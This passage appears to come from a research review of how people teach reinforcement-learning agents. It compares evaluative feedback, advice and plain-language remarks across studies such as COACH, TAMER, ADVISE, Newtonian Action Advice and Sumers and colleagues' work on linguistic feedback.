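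The persistence shows that people don't readily switch to using rewards as incentives, but it could have more than one cause. A participant who watches a dog pace outside the house may think it hasn't understood and repeat the lesson more emphatically. Or they may suspect that the praise is the problem but not know how to fix it.

### Feedback that depends on what the learner usually does

A teacher who stops praising a dog once it has learned a task may be judging each action against what the dog normally does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. A "bad" dog walked straight across them, an "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

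The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples. The dog then behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, and the researchers compared the feedback participants gave its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
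| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it was not. This is a problem for TAMER, which assumes an action deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. It is also a problem for the action-signalling learner, which would count the praise for a formerly bad dog as evidence that the teacher wanted the long route.

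MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that learners should treat feedback as an advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning that measures how much better or worse an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action *a* now and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose the bad route is worth 2, the long route 5 and the best route 8. For a dog that nearly always takes the bad route, the long route has an advantage of about 5 − 2 = 3. Once the dog takes each of those two routes half the time, its usual behaviour is worth 3.5, so the advantage of the long route falls to 1.5. The advantage is 0 when the dog always takes the long route, and −3 when it has moved on to the best route. A teacher whose feedback follows the advantage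 will therefore praise a mediocre action at first, praise it less as the dog improves, and punish it once the dog usually does better.

The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses each piece of feedback to change the policy directly, rather than storing it as a reward to collect later. Positive feedback makes the learner more likely to repeat the action in that state, and negative feedback makes it less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

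The table shows that people's feedback depends on the dog's past behaviour, but they don't seem to calculate advantages. An "alright" dog that takes its usual route has an advantage of 0, but people punished it at least as much as they punished the good dog that had got worse. They may have been losing patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of feedback.

### COACH and TAMER on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose a new movement every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the researchers, used a Wii controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer taught by building on earlier lessons.

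One of TAMER's failures shows how the same button press can have opposite effects. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

If TAMER had predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a reward of 1 for staying would mean that staying was worse than predicted, and could lower TAMER's estimate for staying below its estimate for moving. COACH treats the same reward as a sign that staying was better than usual, so the robot becomes more likely to stay. COACH's interpretation is the right one when a person gives less praise because the robot has already learned what to do.

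To handle reaction time and sparse feedback, COACH applied each press to a series of recent actions. A +4 reached much further back than a +1, so the trainer could reinforce a whole sequence at the end. But this can bring back a version of the pacing problem, because praise for a step forward also strengthens the step back that came just before it. The robot results come from demonstrations by an expert who knew how the algorithm worked, so they provide little evidence of how well other people could train with it.

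### Objections and later tests

The grid made cycles easy to create and find. The virtual dogs had no motives besides the feedback, whereas a real dog may get tired or want to go indoors. In the pacing illustration, a penalty of about 0.12 per step would be enough to make the dog go into the house. The dogs also learned about each tile separately, while a teacher would expect a dog to recognise a path. Ho and colleagues do not settle whether parents create cycles that their children learn to exploit.

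All the participants worked online for small payments and knew that the dogs and the boy were virtual. The payments probably matter less than the lack of a lasting relationship with the learner, since an owner who lives with a dog for years has more time to notice that it is acting to get treats.

The experiments also studied teachers rather than learners. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that learners do better if they treat feedback from other people as information about how valuable an action is. Their example is a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing that way after the mentor stops reading his work, whereas someone writing only for the praise would stop. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with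 a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. This finding is about people's expectations and doesn't show how a child or a dog learns from punishment.

Another objection is that participants knew too little about the learner to adjust. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave people much more information. They recruited 791 online participants to teach dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The screen showed the dog's current estimates and the move it planned on each tile. As they moved the slider, about half of the participants also saw how their feedback would change those estimates.

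The dog started next to the door but had to learn to head for it from every tile. The best strategy was to drive it away from the door and then teach it to come back. An ideal teacher needed 11 steps on average to do this, and people had 40 steps available.

| Learner | Dogs taught, with preview | Dogs taught, without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learning, discount 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
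| Q-learning, discount 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learning, discount 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Action-signalling, adds up feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Action-signalling, averages feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

People did best with dogs that ignored future rewards, and the preview did not significantly change how often they succeeded. Not knowing how the learner worked therefore seems unlikely to explain all of the earlier result. But the action-signalling dogs also did poorly, which is unexpected given Ho and colleagues' experiments.

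The likely reason is how much weight each learner gives to old feedback. As Chuang and colleagues show, the dog that averages feedback differs from a Q-learner with a discount of 0 only in how fast it learns. The Q-learners here had a learning rate of 0.9, so new feedback almost replaced the old. If a dog has had −1 four times for a move and then gets +1, the averaging dog's estimate rises only to −0.6, while the Q-learner's jumps to about 0.8. This task required teachers to teach the wrong move and then reverse it, and a dog that remembers all its feedback is slow to reverse. The action-signalling learner works well when the teacher's idea of the correct action stays the same throughout the lesson, as it did on the path to the house.

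Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, used a set of objects instead of a grid. They asked 243 people to guide a learner to one of 64 objects that differed in six features, such as shape and colour. The learner's choices were scripted. On the second try it got the shape right, and on the third it got the shape and colour right. On the fourth it again chose an object with two correct features, but which two varied between participants.

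People rated the learner's choices on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was −0.27 when the learner kept the shape and found one new feature, −0.93 when it kept only the colour and found one new feature, and −1.32 when it dropped both and found two new ones. All three choices were equally close to the target and earned the same points, so neither closeness nor points explains the differences. Sarin and Cushman think teachers wanted to establish what the learner had understood before moving on. If so, a machine would need some idea of what its teacher believes about it to interpret a negative rating correctly.

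Some variation in feedback may be noise. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a study of real-time feedback, reports that 50 evaluators gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different moments in three games, and concludes that human feedback is inconsistent. Some of those scores might make sense as judgments of improvement, but a learner that assumed there was a reason behind every score would infer some reasons the evaluators didn't have.

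Comparisons between two clips, as used in RLHF, raise the same problem of interpretation. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of one car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. If people preferred the clip with the higher total reward, they would choose the first, because only the second car has hit anything. Most people would presumably choose the second, because its driver made better decisions. The paper found that a model based on how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions improved on the usual model, which is based on total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many systems nonetheless learn from real people's choices as if those choices depended on total reward.

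## Judging the last action or advising the next

Sophie's guidance button was added to the reward channel, so everyone in that study who could advise could also judge. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) had one group of people judge a simulated car and another group advise it. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) had the same people judge one agent and advise another. Advice worked better than judgment in both studies, but part of its advantage came from timing, how much each message could contain and how the learners used it.

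### Two keys and half a second

Bignold and colleagues used Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task from the TAMER experiments. At each step the car accelerates left, accelerates right or coasts. The best policy is to accelerate in the direction the car is moving, so the researchers could check every message against the right answer.

The 20 participants were university students with no experience of machine learning. They had a five-minute introduction on how to solve the task. Ten of them judged the car's last action by pressing a yes key, which added 1 to its reward, or a no key, which subtracted 1. The other ten chose the car's next action by pressing left or right. Both groups had 500 milliseconds to respond at each step, though they could change this limit, and they could always do nothing. They stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

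The advisers sent messages on more than twice as many steps as the judges did, and their messages were about twice as accurate. They also responded to nearly twice as large a share of the steps, which is the fairer measure of engagement because a car that learns sooner leaves fewer steps to comment on.

On average, 66 percent of the judgments were positive, and every judge said yes more often than no. An untrained car chooses more or less at random, and usually only one of its three actions is right, so a judge who commented on every action would at first have said mostly no. Bignold and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to comment on actions they think are correct. Some judges may also have been trying to encourage the car. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues recount in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that people used the evaluation channel less for encouragement when Thomaz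 and Breazeal gave them a separate button for motivating the learner.

With ten people in each group, one or two unusually keen advisers could account for much of the difference in engagement. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Bignold and colleagues set their threshold at 11.46 percent because they had so few participants. That is also the p-value (0.1146) of one of their comparisons, on how well people thought the car followed them. A small sample is a poor reason to relax the standard. At the usual threshold, the differences in accuracy and in the number of steps with a message (p = 0.037) are significant, but the difference in the share of steps with a message (p = 0.11) is not.

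More messages are not necessarily better, either. In similar experiments for a master's thesis, *Learning from Human Feedback*, Kircher (2019) noticed that most people kept advising a car that had already learned what to do. In a follow-up, people gave significantly fewer judgments as training went on, but the amount of advice did not drop significantly. Kircher suggests that a judge has to watch what the car is doing, while an adviser can press the right key without noticing whether the car still needs the advice.

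### Why late advice is usually still right

Bignold and colleagues think the difference in accuracy comes mainly from latency, the time people take to decide on a message and press the key. Suppose the car is rolling to the right, so "right" will be correct for the next ten steps. An adviser who presses the key one step late still gives correct advice. But if a judge sees the car accelerate right and presses "yes" only after it has accelerated left, the program rewards the mistake.

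If an untrained car picks among its three actions at random, a "yes" that arrives one step late applies to a correct action a third of the time, and a late "no" applies to an incorrect one two thirds of the time. This experiment had two yeses for every no, so by this rough calculation a judge who assessed every action correctly but always answered one step late would score about 44 percent.

The advisers' mistakes fit this account. They were most common where the correct direction changes, which is where late advice would go wrong. The judges' mistakes followed no obvious pattern.

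Judging this car may also be harder than advising it. An adviser only has to see which way the car is moving, while a judge also has to check which way it is accelerating. One of Kircher's participants complained about having to watch two things at once to judge, although another found judging easier because the screen showed the acceleration. Bignold and colleagues did not vary the delay, so they can't say how much of the gap the delay explains.

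Designers can reduce the problem without changing the channel. Kircher's program applied each judgment to whatever the car had done between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds earlier, whereas Bignold and colleagues' program applied it to the latest action. Cederborg and colleagues made their agent stand still after each move so that people had time to judge it. Late advice is harmless only when the right action stays the same for a while; a robot told to turn left just after it has passed the junction could drive into a wall.

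Bignold and colleagues set out to study the people, not to compare how well the cars learned. For that comparison, they cite an earlier experiment with an algorithm called ADVISE. They say advice outperformed evaluation in that experiment, but that is not what the original paper describes.

### Policy shaping and ADVISE

*Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, introduced ADVISE and states that the agent receives a "right" or "wrong" label after it has acted, so ADVISE is an evaluation channel. Bignold and colleagues mistakenly describe it as asking a person to recommend an action, probably because of its name and because *Policy Shaping* calls the labels "policy advice". In the paper's experiments, the simulated teacher gave every learner the same kind of label, and the learners differed only in how they used it. The experiments therefore can't show that advice teaches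 faster than evaluation.

What it does test is a way of interpreting judgments. In policy shaping, a judgment is evidence about which action is correct, and the program never converts it into a reward. ADVISE counts the "right" labels for an action in a given state and subtracts the "wrong" ones to get Δ (delta). It also needs an estimate of C, the probability that any one label is correct. If a correct and an incorrect action are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the action is correct is:

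C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C is 0.9 and an action has three "right" labels and one "wrong" one, Δ is 2 and the probability is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Five labels of each kind give a Δ of 0 and a probability of 0.5, the same as with no labels. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing and the labels have no effect.

The action-signalling dogs made the same calculation, and mild praise counted for them like a label with a C of 0.73.

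ADVISE then combines the teacher's labels with what the agent has learned from the game. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible moves, only one of which can be best. The agent's own experience gives left a probability of 80 percent, while the labels give right a probability of 99 percent. The products are 0.8 × 0.01 for left and 0.2 × 0.99 for right, so the agent goes right about 96 percent of the time.

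Griffith and colleagues tested ADVISE in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger against three methods that turn the labels into rewards or values. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means no better than a learner without a teacher. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, ADVISE scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and the others between 0.34 and 0.58. In Frogger it scored 0.45 and the others 0.16 or less. When only 55 percent of the labels were correct, the other three methods scored below 0 in Pac-Man, while ADVISE scored about 0. The method that added the labels to the game's reward sometimes made Pac-Man move back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came near, much as the virtual dogs had paced for praise.

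These comparisons gave ADVISE the true value of C, which would be unknown with a real person. When Griffith and colleagues set the estimate of C to 0.55 for a teacher who was right 80 percent of the time, most of the benefit disappeared. Overestimating C did no harm in that test, but they warn that it can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

### Newtonian Action Advice

Krening and Feigh compared policy shaping with an algorithm of their own that does take recommendations. They call it Newtonian Action Advice, after the principle that a moving object keeps moving until a force acts on it. A spoken "right" pushes the agent to the right, and "friction" ends the push after a set number of steps. At each step, the program works as follows:

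1. If the person has just given advice, it stores the advice for the current state, replacing any older advice there, and the agent follows it immediately.
2. If an earlier push is still going, the agent continues in that direction, and the program stores the same advice for the current state unless that state already has some.
3. If no push is going but the current state has stored advice, the agent follows that.
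4. Otherwise, the agent chooses from its own estimates, which it learns from the game's rewards throughout.

With friction set to five steps, saying "right" once at the start of a corridor covers five squares. Whenever the agent returns to any of them, it goes right without being told again. If the person says "down" on the third square, that advice replaces "right" there and starts a new push.

Sophie's guidance affected only her next choice, but here each piece of advice also sets a rule for later choices. The advice channel can therefore carry two meanings. A person who says "right" may mean "always go right here" or "go right this once, because something is in the way", and the program treats both as rules for the future. The person can overwrite a mistaken rule only by noticing the mistake and giving new advice.

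Krening and Feigh demonstrated the algorithm in Radiation World, a game in which the agent must find an injured person and take them to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak. The shortest route runs next to the radiation. A simulated teacher needed only two words to teach it, "down" and "right", and the agent finished in 10 steps with a reward of 102. A safer route needed four words and took 12 steps, with a reward of 100. In both cases the agent followed the route from the first attempt.

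The detour scores slightly worse in the game, but it is the better result for someone who wants the agent to stay away from the radiation. A learner that only maximises reward would eventually abandon it. Krening and Feigh likewise distinguish learning speed from fidelity to intent. Newtonian Action Advice helps with fidelity because stored advice always overrides the agent's own estimates.

Policy shaping protects such a preference less firmly. Suppose long practice has made the agent 99.9 percent sure that the short route is better at some fork, and the person has approved the detour twice. With C at 0.9, the agent would take the detour only about 7.5 percent of the time. Two more approvals would raise that to 87 percent, so the person could keep the agent on the detour but might have to keep approving it. The difference comes from the rule that the latest human message takes precedence.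 A designer could apply that rule to judgments too, for instance by having the agent never repeat an action that the person has called wrong.

The same rule makes bad advice persist. Krening and Feigh tried a simulated teacher that gave advice on a random 20 percent of steps. An agent that followed each piece of advice for five steps did better at first than one that followed it for a single step, but worse later. The five-step agent had stored advice for squares next to walls and kept walking into the walls. Krening and Feigh argue that a real person would have quickly noticed and corrected this, so they regard it as a flaw in the simulated teacher. That seems fair while someone is watching, but once the person leaves, nobody is there to overwrite the advice.

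They also compared the two algorithms directly, using a simulated teacher that had a correct move for every square. For Newtonian Action Advice, the teacher gave the agent that move, and for policy shaping, it indicated whether the agent had made it. The agent learned faster under Newtonian Action Advice with input on 20 percent of steps than under policy shaping with input on 98 percent.

### Radiation World with people

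Twenty-four people aged 18 to 62 then trained both agents by voice, half starting with each. They gave advice using the four words "up", "down", "left" and "right". When judging, they could say whatever they liked, such as "good job" or "you're wasting time", and a program sorted their remarks into positive and negative.

The advised agent took people less time to train, needed fewer steps to finish the task and earned more reward on average. Participants found it less frustrating, more intelligent, quicker to respond and clearer in how it used what they said. They also rated it better at doing the task as they intended. That rating is the study's closest measure of fidelity with real people, and the difference was the least certain of the five (p = 0.035).

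The number of messages did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.26). Krening and Feigh conclude that both took the same effort, although a test with 24 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The judgments were also harder to process. The program that sorted them had learned to recognise positive and negative language from film reviews, and it may have misread some remarks. A direction word is less likely to be misread once the speech recognition has transcribed it correctly.

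The reward figures also seem to come from training, when the advised agent was often doing what a person had just told it to do, so a good score may partly reflect that person's skill. It is safer to test the agent after the person has stopped helping, as Kircher did.

### The same channels with a different learner

In Kircher's first study, five people trained a car in Mountain Car three times through each channel. The car got no reward from the game, so it could learn only from its trainer. The judged car used TAMER, and the advised car learned to predict what its trainer would advise. After training, each car made 100 attempts alone. The advised cars reached the flag in 90.2 percent of attempts and the judged cars in 18.4 percent.

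The cars trained with judgments had often got stuck accelerating in one direction. Kircher thought the learner was too sensitive to mistaken feedback and changed how the program represented each combination of state and action. Kircher also gave people longer breaks between attempts and let them stop early. With five new participants, the success rates were 75 percent for advice and 72 percent for judgments.

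The studies are tiny, and the participants and the breaks changed along with the program. Still, a gap of 72 percentage points shrank to 3 while the channels stayed the same. The advised cars also did worse than before when they drove without human help, although they had done about as well during training. Kircher suggests that the new program captured the advice less well, which nobody could see while people were still steering.

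Advice also worked better than judging in Kircher's other tasks. In one test of Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, Kircher was the only trainer and achieved a success rate of 83.6 percent by advising and 0 percent by judging. Advice was also much better when five people taught a taxi to collect passengers on a grid and could send only 20 messages per attempt.

### How much a message can contain

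One possible reason for this pattern is that advice contains more information when there are more actions to choose from. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Naming one of *n* equally likely actions takes log₂(*n*) bits, so advice contains one bit if there are two actions, two bits if there are four and three if there are eight. A yes-or-no evaluation contains at most one bit, however many actions there are.

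Judging an agent's last action often gives it less information than advising it on the next. If an agent moves at random in one of four directions and only one is right, the judgment will be "no" three times out of four. An answer that predictable carries about 0.81 bits on average. An adviser can identify the right direction in one word, while a judge needs 2.5 judgments on average for the agent to find it, if the agent tries the directions in random order without repeats.

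Advice can carry more information than a judgment, which may bias a comparison between the two. This applies to Radiation World, where Krening and Feigh's participants sent similar numbers of messages to both agents, but each piece of advice could contain more than twice as much information as a judgment. The advice also spread to neighbouring squares, while a judgment counted only for the action it followed. Bignold and colleagues raise the same possible bias in the ADVISE experiment, but it doesn't apply there because all of the learners received yes-or-no labels.

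The confound is much smaller in Mountain Car. Bignold and colleagues gave both groups two keys, so message size can't explain why the advisers were more accurate. Their channels were well matched, but their study provides little evidence about learning. Krening and Feigh measured learning, with poorly matched channels. Kircher's results come closest to measuring learning with matched channels. With two useful actions, as in Mountain Car, the channels ended up almost equal once Kircher had changed the learner. In Lunar Lander, which has four useful actions, advice was far ahead. Kircher had so few trainers that this difference between the tasks is only suggestive.

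A proper test could use a maze in which every junction has exactly two exits. "Wrong" would then mean "take the other exit", so a perfect judge would tell the agent as much as a perfect adviser. Any remaining difference between the two channels would have to come from how people use them or from the learning algorithm, which researchers could hold fixed.

Information can't be the only reason advice does better with people. In Kircher's simulations, advice and judgments performed very similarly, even on the taxi task. Unlike the simulated teachers, people changed how they gave feedback during training, which may have hurt the judged agents more than the advised ones.

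### Obedience and frustration

The participants in Radiation World may have disliked the agent they judged partly because it didn't visibly respond to them. An agent told "left" turns left at once, but one told "that is a bad idea" only adjusts a probability, which the person can't see, as with Sophie.

*Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, a 2021 follow-up by Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, kept the advice channel the same and varied how the agents responded to advice. People used arrow keys to advise four agents in a maze they could see only in part. One agent followed each instruction for one step and another for five. A third followed instructions only 60 percent of the time, and the last waited two seconds before obeying. Twenty-four people took part in a version without hazards and 30 in a version where stepping into water ended the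 attempt.

People consistently gave the unreliable agent the worst ratings. When asked to write about what had frustrated them, 67 percent of participants in the version without hazards and 50 percent in the version with hazards mentioned whether the agent did as they said. An advice channel can therefore frustrate people if the agent ignores it, and some of the advised agent's popularity in Radiation World probably came from its obedience. An agent that is judged rather than advised can also respond visibly, as Sophie did in the undo experiment.

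People don't always want an immediate response. In an earlier study where they could see the whole map, they rated the two-second delay worst. In the partly hidden maze, they liked the delayed agent about as much as the two reliable agents that obeyed at once, and in the version with water it caused the least frustration. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a short delay in such settings to give people time to decide. However, the delay made the agent take longer to train when there was water to avoid.

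### When a person can judge but not advise

All of these tasks suit advisers, because Bignold and colleagues told their participants the solution, and the way through a small maze is easy to see. Judging has its clearest advantage when a person can recognise a good result but doesn't know how to produce one, as with OpenAI's backflip.

In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020) gave a robot separate channels for advice and evaluation, so that people could suggest its next action if they knew a good one, or rate an action afterwards if they hadn't been able to foresee its effect.

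A person who can't advise an agent well may not do better by judging it. In Kircher's Lunar Lander study, two beginners each trained one agent by advising and another by judging, and the agents also received the game's own reward. The best of the four landed successfully in only 1 percent of attempts. When the beginners tried again a week later, one reached 44 percent by advising, but neither got above 1 percent by judging.

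Judging can also help when there are several good ways to do something. Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 people to watch recordings of Pac-Man and press one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". A policy-shaping agent then used their judgments while practising for 1,000 games. A simulated teacher with one reliable strategy for winning judged the same recordings.

| Average score over 1,000 games | Smaller gain from teaching | Larger gain from teaching |
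|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The columns show results for two different boards. People taught better than the simulated teacher on both, though Cederborg and colleagues had expected the opposite. They found that the simulated teacher had marked good moves as bad because those moves weren't part of its own winning strategy. People may have done better because they approved of several strategies. An adviser who names a single move could narrow the agent's options in the same way as the simulated teacher did, especially if the agent treats the advice as a standing order.

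Some feedback also falls between a verdict and an instruction. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, in which a person picks from a few options to show how the agent could improve its action. For example, someone might tell a robot to go further left without knowing how far. This gives more information than a rating and doesn't require the person to know the best action. They still have to know which change would be an improvement, and someone judging a backflip may not.

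## Instructions, descriptions and verdicts in plain language

In Radiation World, trainers could give one agent four spoken directions and judge the other. Someone who types freely can judge, advise and explain in a single message. One text box can therefore replace several buttons if the learner can tell judgments, advice and explanations apart.

### Turning remarks into beliefs about reward

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built AI learners that sort what people write before learning from it. They first watched people teach each other in a two-player game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, which lay in groups of five in the four corners. The other player, the teacher, could see each shape's value, from −10 to 10 points, and sent chat messages after each round.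 A shape's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its outline determined how large the value was.

The researchers sorted the teachers' remarks into three kinds. Evaluative remarks are judgments, such as "Good job", and imperative remarks are corrections, such as "Top left would have been better". Descriptive remarks, such as "I think Yellow is bad", give information about the teacher's preferences that applies in every round.

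A standard program then scores how positive or negative the wording is, on a scale from −30 to 30. The kind of remark determines which shapes the score applies to: the ones the robot collected, the ones in the corner the teacher named, or the ones the teacher described. The learner assumes that the score is roughly the average value of those shapes:

score = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + noise

Each *w* is the unknown value of one type of shape, and each *f* is that type's share of the shapes in question. After every remark, the learner uses Bayes' rule to revise its estimates of the values.

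Suppose the robot has just collected three pink squares and a blue circle, and all its estimates are 0. The teacher writes "Good job", which scores +10 in this example. With the researchers' settings, the estimate for pink squares rises to about 11.6 and the estimate for blue circles to about 3.9. If blue circles are bad, the praise has misled the robot about them. If the teacher had written "Pink squares are good" with the same score, the estimate for pink squares would have risen to 9.8 and the estimate for blue circles would have stayed at 0.

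A sorting mistake does more damage. If the teacher writes "Blue circles are bad", which scores −10, and the program mistakes it for a judgment of the last round, pink squares fall to −11.6 and blue circles only to −3.9. The learner will then avoid pink squares most, though the teacher never mentioned them.

The sorting program had learned from 685 remarks that the researchers labelled by hand. It scored 0.86 on F1, a measure that equals 1 for perfect sorting and falls with missed cases and false alarms.

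### How the learners compared with people

The 104 pairs of players each played ten rounds. By the program's count, 63 percent of rounds contained evaluative remarks, 34 percent descriptive ones and 6 percent imperative ones. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise and criticism as the learner improved. Imperative remarks may have been rare because it was easier to say which shapes were good than to spell out the best route.

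Sumers and colleagues then recruited 148 more people to teach three artificial learners. The literal learner worked as described above. The pragmatic learner did the same but also assumed that a shape mentioned without praise or blame ("pink circles") is good, and that shapes the teacher doesn't mention are not worth collecting. The third was a small neural network that predicted the values from the words and the shapes collected, with no explicit sorting.

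| Learner | Average score, as % of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner came close to matching the human learners, even though they had extra help from seeing their score after each round, which the artificial learners did not see. It outperformed the literal learner only because it better guessed what teachers meant, since both used the same sorting program.

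The researchers also tested each kind of remark separately, using messages from the first experiment and 100 new levels. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 percent with descriptions alone, 50.4 with evaluations, 31.7 with imperatives and 52.5 with all three mixed together. Descriptions were the most useful to it, though they were not the most common kind of remark. The neural network had trouble with descriptions of what was bad, which were rare in its training messages.

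### Why instructions suit one situation and descriptions suit many

An instruction names an action to take, while a description gives information about what makes actions good or bad. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues worked out when each is more useful.

Their task is a contextual bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses from a set of options and its choice doesn't affect which options come next. The options are mushrooms, and each mushroom's value is the sum of its two features. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth +1, a plain cap 0 and stripes −1, so a spotted green mushroom is worth 3 and a striped blue one −3. Each patch contains three of the nine possible mushrooms, which makes 84 possible patches.

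A speaker who knows all the values sees the first patch and can say one thing. The listener, who knows none of the values, then picks one mushroom from that patch and one from each later patch, which the speaker can't see. The total number of patches is the horizon, *H*. When *H* is 1, the speaker supervises the listener's only choice, but when *H* is large, the listener mostly acts alone.

The simplest listener takes everything literally. Given an instruction, it picks the named mushroom whenever it can and otherwise picks at random. Given a description, it uses the stated value for that feature and assumes all other features are worth 0 on average. It then favours the mushrooms it expects to be better, and is about 20 times as likely to pick one it values at 1 as one it values at 0.

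The speaker rates each possible message *u* by the average reward per patch that it would bring the listener:

U(u) = (1/H) × U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u)

U_present is the expected reward in the visible patch, and U_future is the average expected reward over all 84 patches. The speaker chooses a message with probability proportional to exp(βU), so a higher β makes it choose the best message more reliably.

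Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a plain blue one (−2). The table shows the total reward a literal listener can expect after hearing each of three messages.

| Message | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| "Spots are worth +1" | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.46 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 0.61 | 3.16 |

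The instruction guarantees the best choice in the first patch. But only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and in the rest the listener has to guess, so the instruction brings an average of 0.25 in each later patch. The message about green is useless in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but brings about 1.28 in each later one. The message about spots helps in the first patch and in later ones, and is narrowly the best of the three for two patches.

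Instructions become more useful when more options are in view, because a single feature may no longer be enough to identify the best one. When Sumers and colleagues simulated patches of five mushrooms instead of three, instructions had a larger advantage at short horizons. This may be why the one-word directions in Radiation World worked so well, since the person was watching and the agent needed a move for the square it was on.

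### Working out how far a message applies

A literal listener learns nothing from "Take the spotted red one" about any other mushroom. A pragmatic listener asks what values would have led a helpful speaker to choose that message. If it doesn't know how far ahead the speaker was thinking, it considers every possibility:

P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

Here *w* is a full set of feature values, *s* is the visible patch, and the sum runs over the possible horizons *H*. P(u | w, s, H) is the probability that a speaker with those values and that horizon would choose the message *u*. An instruction suggests the speaker was thinking mainly of the current patch, so the listener draws only cautious conclusions about other patches. A description suggests the speaker was also thinking of later patches.

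To test this, Sumers and colleagues asked people to act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. They recruited 119 people online and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, who were visiting one, two or four patches, and the guides sent 2,772 messages in all. Nearly all the guides used both instructions and descriptions. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others.

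The researchers gave these messages to several artificial listeners and calculated how well each would do in an average patch, where the best possible score is 1.75. The literal listener scored 0.79. A pragmatic listener scored 0.83 when it assumed every guide was thinking of only one patch, and 0.91 when it assumed four. The listener that inferred the horizon scored 0.94, slightly more than one given the true horizon (0.93).

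Almost all of the benefit came from instructions. Looking beyond the literal meaning raised the average reward from an instruction by 0.42 but lowered the reward from a description by 0.07. The model predicted that guides would exaggerate, because saying that spots are worth +2 makes the listener more likely to pick the spotted mushroom. People nearly always gave the true value, so the listener discounted honest statements.

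Treating an instruction as a permanent order caused a different problem. In a further simulation, listeners could learn from the rewards they received as well as from messages. A literal listener told to take plain green mushrooms had to keep taking them even after working out that spotted green ones were probably better. Over 25 choices, the literal listener lost 10.23 points compared with perfect play, while the listener that inferred the horizon lost 9.55. A listener that received no messages lost 12.14, so even literal obedience was better than learning from rewards alone. The stored directions in Newtonian Action Advice carry the same risk.

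*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that a listener can do worse by reading too much into a message than by taking it literally. When the speaker meant only the current patch, a pragmatic listener that believed the speaker was thinking far ahead overgeneralised.

However, the guides clicked a button labelled either "Instruct Them" or "Teach Them" and then chose from menus instead of writing freely. The listener therefore always knew whether it had received an instruction or a description, and exactly what the words referred to. The experiment shows how much a learner can infer when separate buttons identify the kind of message.

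### When words beat showing

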